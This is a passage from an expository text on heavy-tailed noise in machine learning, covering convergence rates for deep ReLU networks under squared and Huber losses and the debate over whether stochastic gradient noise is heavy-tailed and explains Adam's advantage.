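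A loss can also have gradients too small for the network to learn well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the linear loss reached only 12.1% accuracy without any flipped labels, compared with 66.6% for cross-entropy. An untrained network gives each class a probability p of about 0.01. At that point, the slope with respect to the labelled class's score has a magnitude of about 0.01 for the linear loss, 1 − p, and 0.99 for cross-entropy, −ln p. Early in training, the linear loss therefore gives correctly labelled examples that the network has yet to learn as little weight as mislabelled ones.

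### Deep networks and heavy-tailed noise

Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, derived convergence rates for regression under heavy-tailed noise with deep networks built from the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. They assumed that the inputs lie in a unit cube, the functions are bounded, and the noise has mean zero and a bounded p-th moment at every input, with p ≥ 2.

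The true function may be a composition of simpler ones. For each component, divide the number of bounded derivatives by the number of inputs, and let β be the smallest of these ratios. With light-tailed noise, least squares reaches a root mean square error of order N^(−β/(2β+1)), up to logarithms. With p moments, the rate becomes

N^(−βν/(2β+ν)),

where ν = 1 − 1/p for the squared loss and ν = 1 − 1/(2p − 1) for a Huber loss whose threshold grows suitably with N. For β = 1, the light-tailed rate is N^(−0.33), and the others are as follows.

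| Finite noise moments p | Squared loss | Huber loss, growing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−0.20) | N^(−0.25) |
| 3 | N^(−0.25) | N^(−0.29) |
| 4 | N^(−0.27) | N^(−0.30) |
| 10 | N^(−0.31) | N^(−0.32) |

When the noise has two finite moments, halving the error takes 32 times as many observations under the squared loss and 16 times as many under the Huber loss, compared with 8 times as many when the noise is light-tailed. No finite number of moments restores the light-tailed rate for either loss, whereas three moments were enough for β = 1 in the smooth classes of Han and Wellner and of Kuchibhotla and Patra. If the noise is symmetric, however, a Huber loss with a fixed threshold reaches the light-tailed rate with only a finite first moment.

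The difference arises because the network can form narrow bumps around single points. Fan and colleagues prove their lower bound by constructing a network that has a smaller loss on the sample than the true function but is far from that function. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the true function is zero and N = 10,000, with noise of 10 or −10 at 100 random points and zero at the rest. Suppose also that the network can form 100 bumps of height 1, one around each outlier and with the same sign as its noise, and that each bump covers ten sample points.

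The bumps reduce the squared loss on each outlier from 100 to 81, a total reduction of 1,900, and add 1 at each of the 900 other points under them. The network with bumps therefore has a total loss 1,000 lower than that of the true function, although it is wrong by 1 on a tenth of the input space, a root mean square error of 0.32. Under the Huber loss with γ = 1, the bumps reduce the loss by only 1 per outlier and add ½ at each of the other 900 points, so the network's total loss is 350 higher than that of the true function.

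Let V = (width × depth)²/N for a given network. Ignoring logarithms, the error due to noise is of order √V under light tails. Under heavy tails, it is of order V^((1−1/p)/2) with the squared loss and √(γV) with the Huber loss, until the threshold γ reaches V^(−1/p). A larger threshold therefore increases this error even for typical samples, unlike in linear regression. The bias under skewed noise is of order γ^(1−p), and balancing it against √(γV) gives γ = V^(−1/(2p−1)).

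A larger network approximates the true function better but can also fit more outliers, so the best size depends on how heavy the noise tails are. For β = 1 and p = 2, the best value of (width × depth)² grows like N^0.2 under the squared loss and N^0.25 under the Huber loss, compared with N^0.33 for light-tailed noise.

These theorems concern functions that minimise, or nearly minimise, the loss on the sample. The lower bound shows that, for some noise distribution, at least one such near-minimiser is far from the true function. It does not establish whether gradient descent would find that one.

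### The dispute over gradient noise

A separate debate concerns heavy tails that arise during training, in the gradient noise. This noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Many analyses treated it as normally distributed because it is an average over the batch. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that it is closer to a stable distribution with infinite variance.

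*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimated the tail index of gradient noise in networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The fully connected networks had 2 to 10 layers and were trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10; a convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A normal distribution has a tail index of 2. The estimate was 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and for the convolutional network it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was large enough to perform well. Larger batches hardly changed the estimate, and a follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports the same.

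Şimşekli and colleagues used this to explain a common belief that stochastic gradient descent tends to settle in wide minima, where models supposedly predict better on new data. With small normal noise, the time the search takes to climb out of a valley grows exponentially with the valley's depth. With stable noise, one large jump can carry it out, so the time depends mainly on the valley's width. In their one-dimensional example with a tail index of 1.1, the search spends about 2.1 times as long in one valley as in another half as wide.

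The method estimates the tail index a by putting the noise in all coordinates into one long list and comparing the typical size of single entries with that of sums of K consecutive entries. The sums are K^(1/a) times larger if every entry has the same stable distribution. This is a strong assumption, and unequal scales can imitate a heavy tail. Suppose every entry is normal, but 1% of the coordinates, spread evenly through the list, have 100 times the standard deviation of the rest. With K = 1,000, the formula gives a tail index of about 1.2.

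Increasing the batch size would not reveal the mistake, because it shrinks all the standard deviations by the same factor and leaves the estimate at 1.2. The published numbers are therefore evidence that the pooled noise is far from a single normal distribution, but they do not establish infinite variance. For fixed weights and a finite training set, the gradient noise takes only finitely many values, so its variance is finite and a stable distribution can only be an approximation.

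In 2020 Zhang and co-authors linked heavy-tailed gradient noise to the success of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam trains language models much faster than plain gradient descent. Later work attributed Adam's advantage to other causes, including rare classes, which in a language model are rare words.

Heavy-tailed class frequencies can slow training even without gradient noise. Suppose each class has its own parameter and the algorithm uses the whole training set at every step. The gradient for a class is then proportional to its share of the examples. Plain gradient descent with small steps therefore needs 100 times as many steps for a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 examples as for one that makes up 1 in 100. Adam's rescaling largely cancels this difference, so Adam fits both classes at a similar speed.

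Both explanations of Adam's advantage concern the path of optimisation. The average training loss, and hence its minimiser, does not depend on how an algorithm draws its batches. For a strictly convex loss, Adam and gradient descent have the same target, and we cannot infer from a tail index of 1.1 for the gradient noise whether outliers dominate the fit. For a deep network, the path can affect which of many minima training reaches, so gradient noise may influence the final function indirectly. The 2019 measurements come from image classifiers with at most tens of millions of parameters, so they are weak evidence about later, far larger language models.
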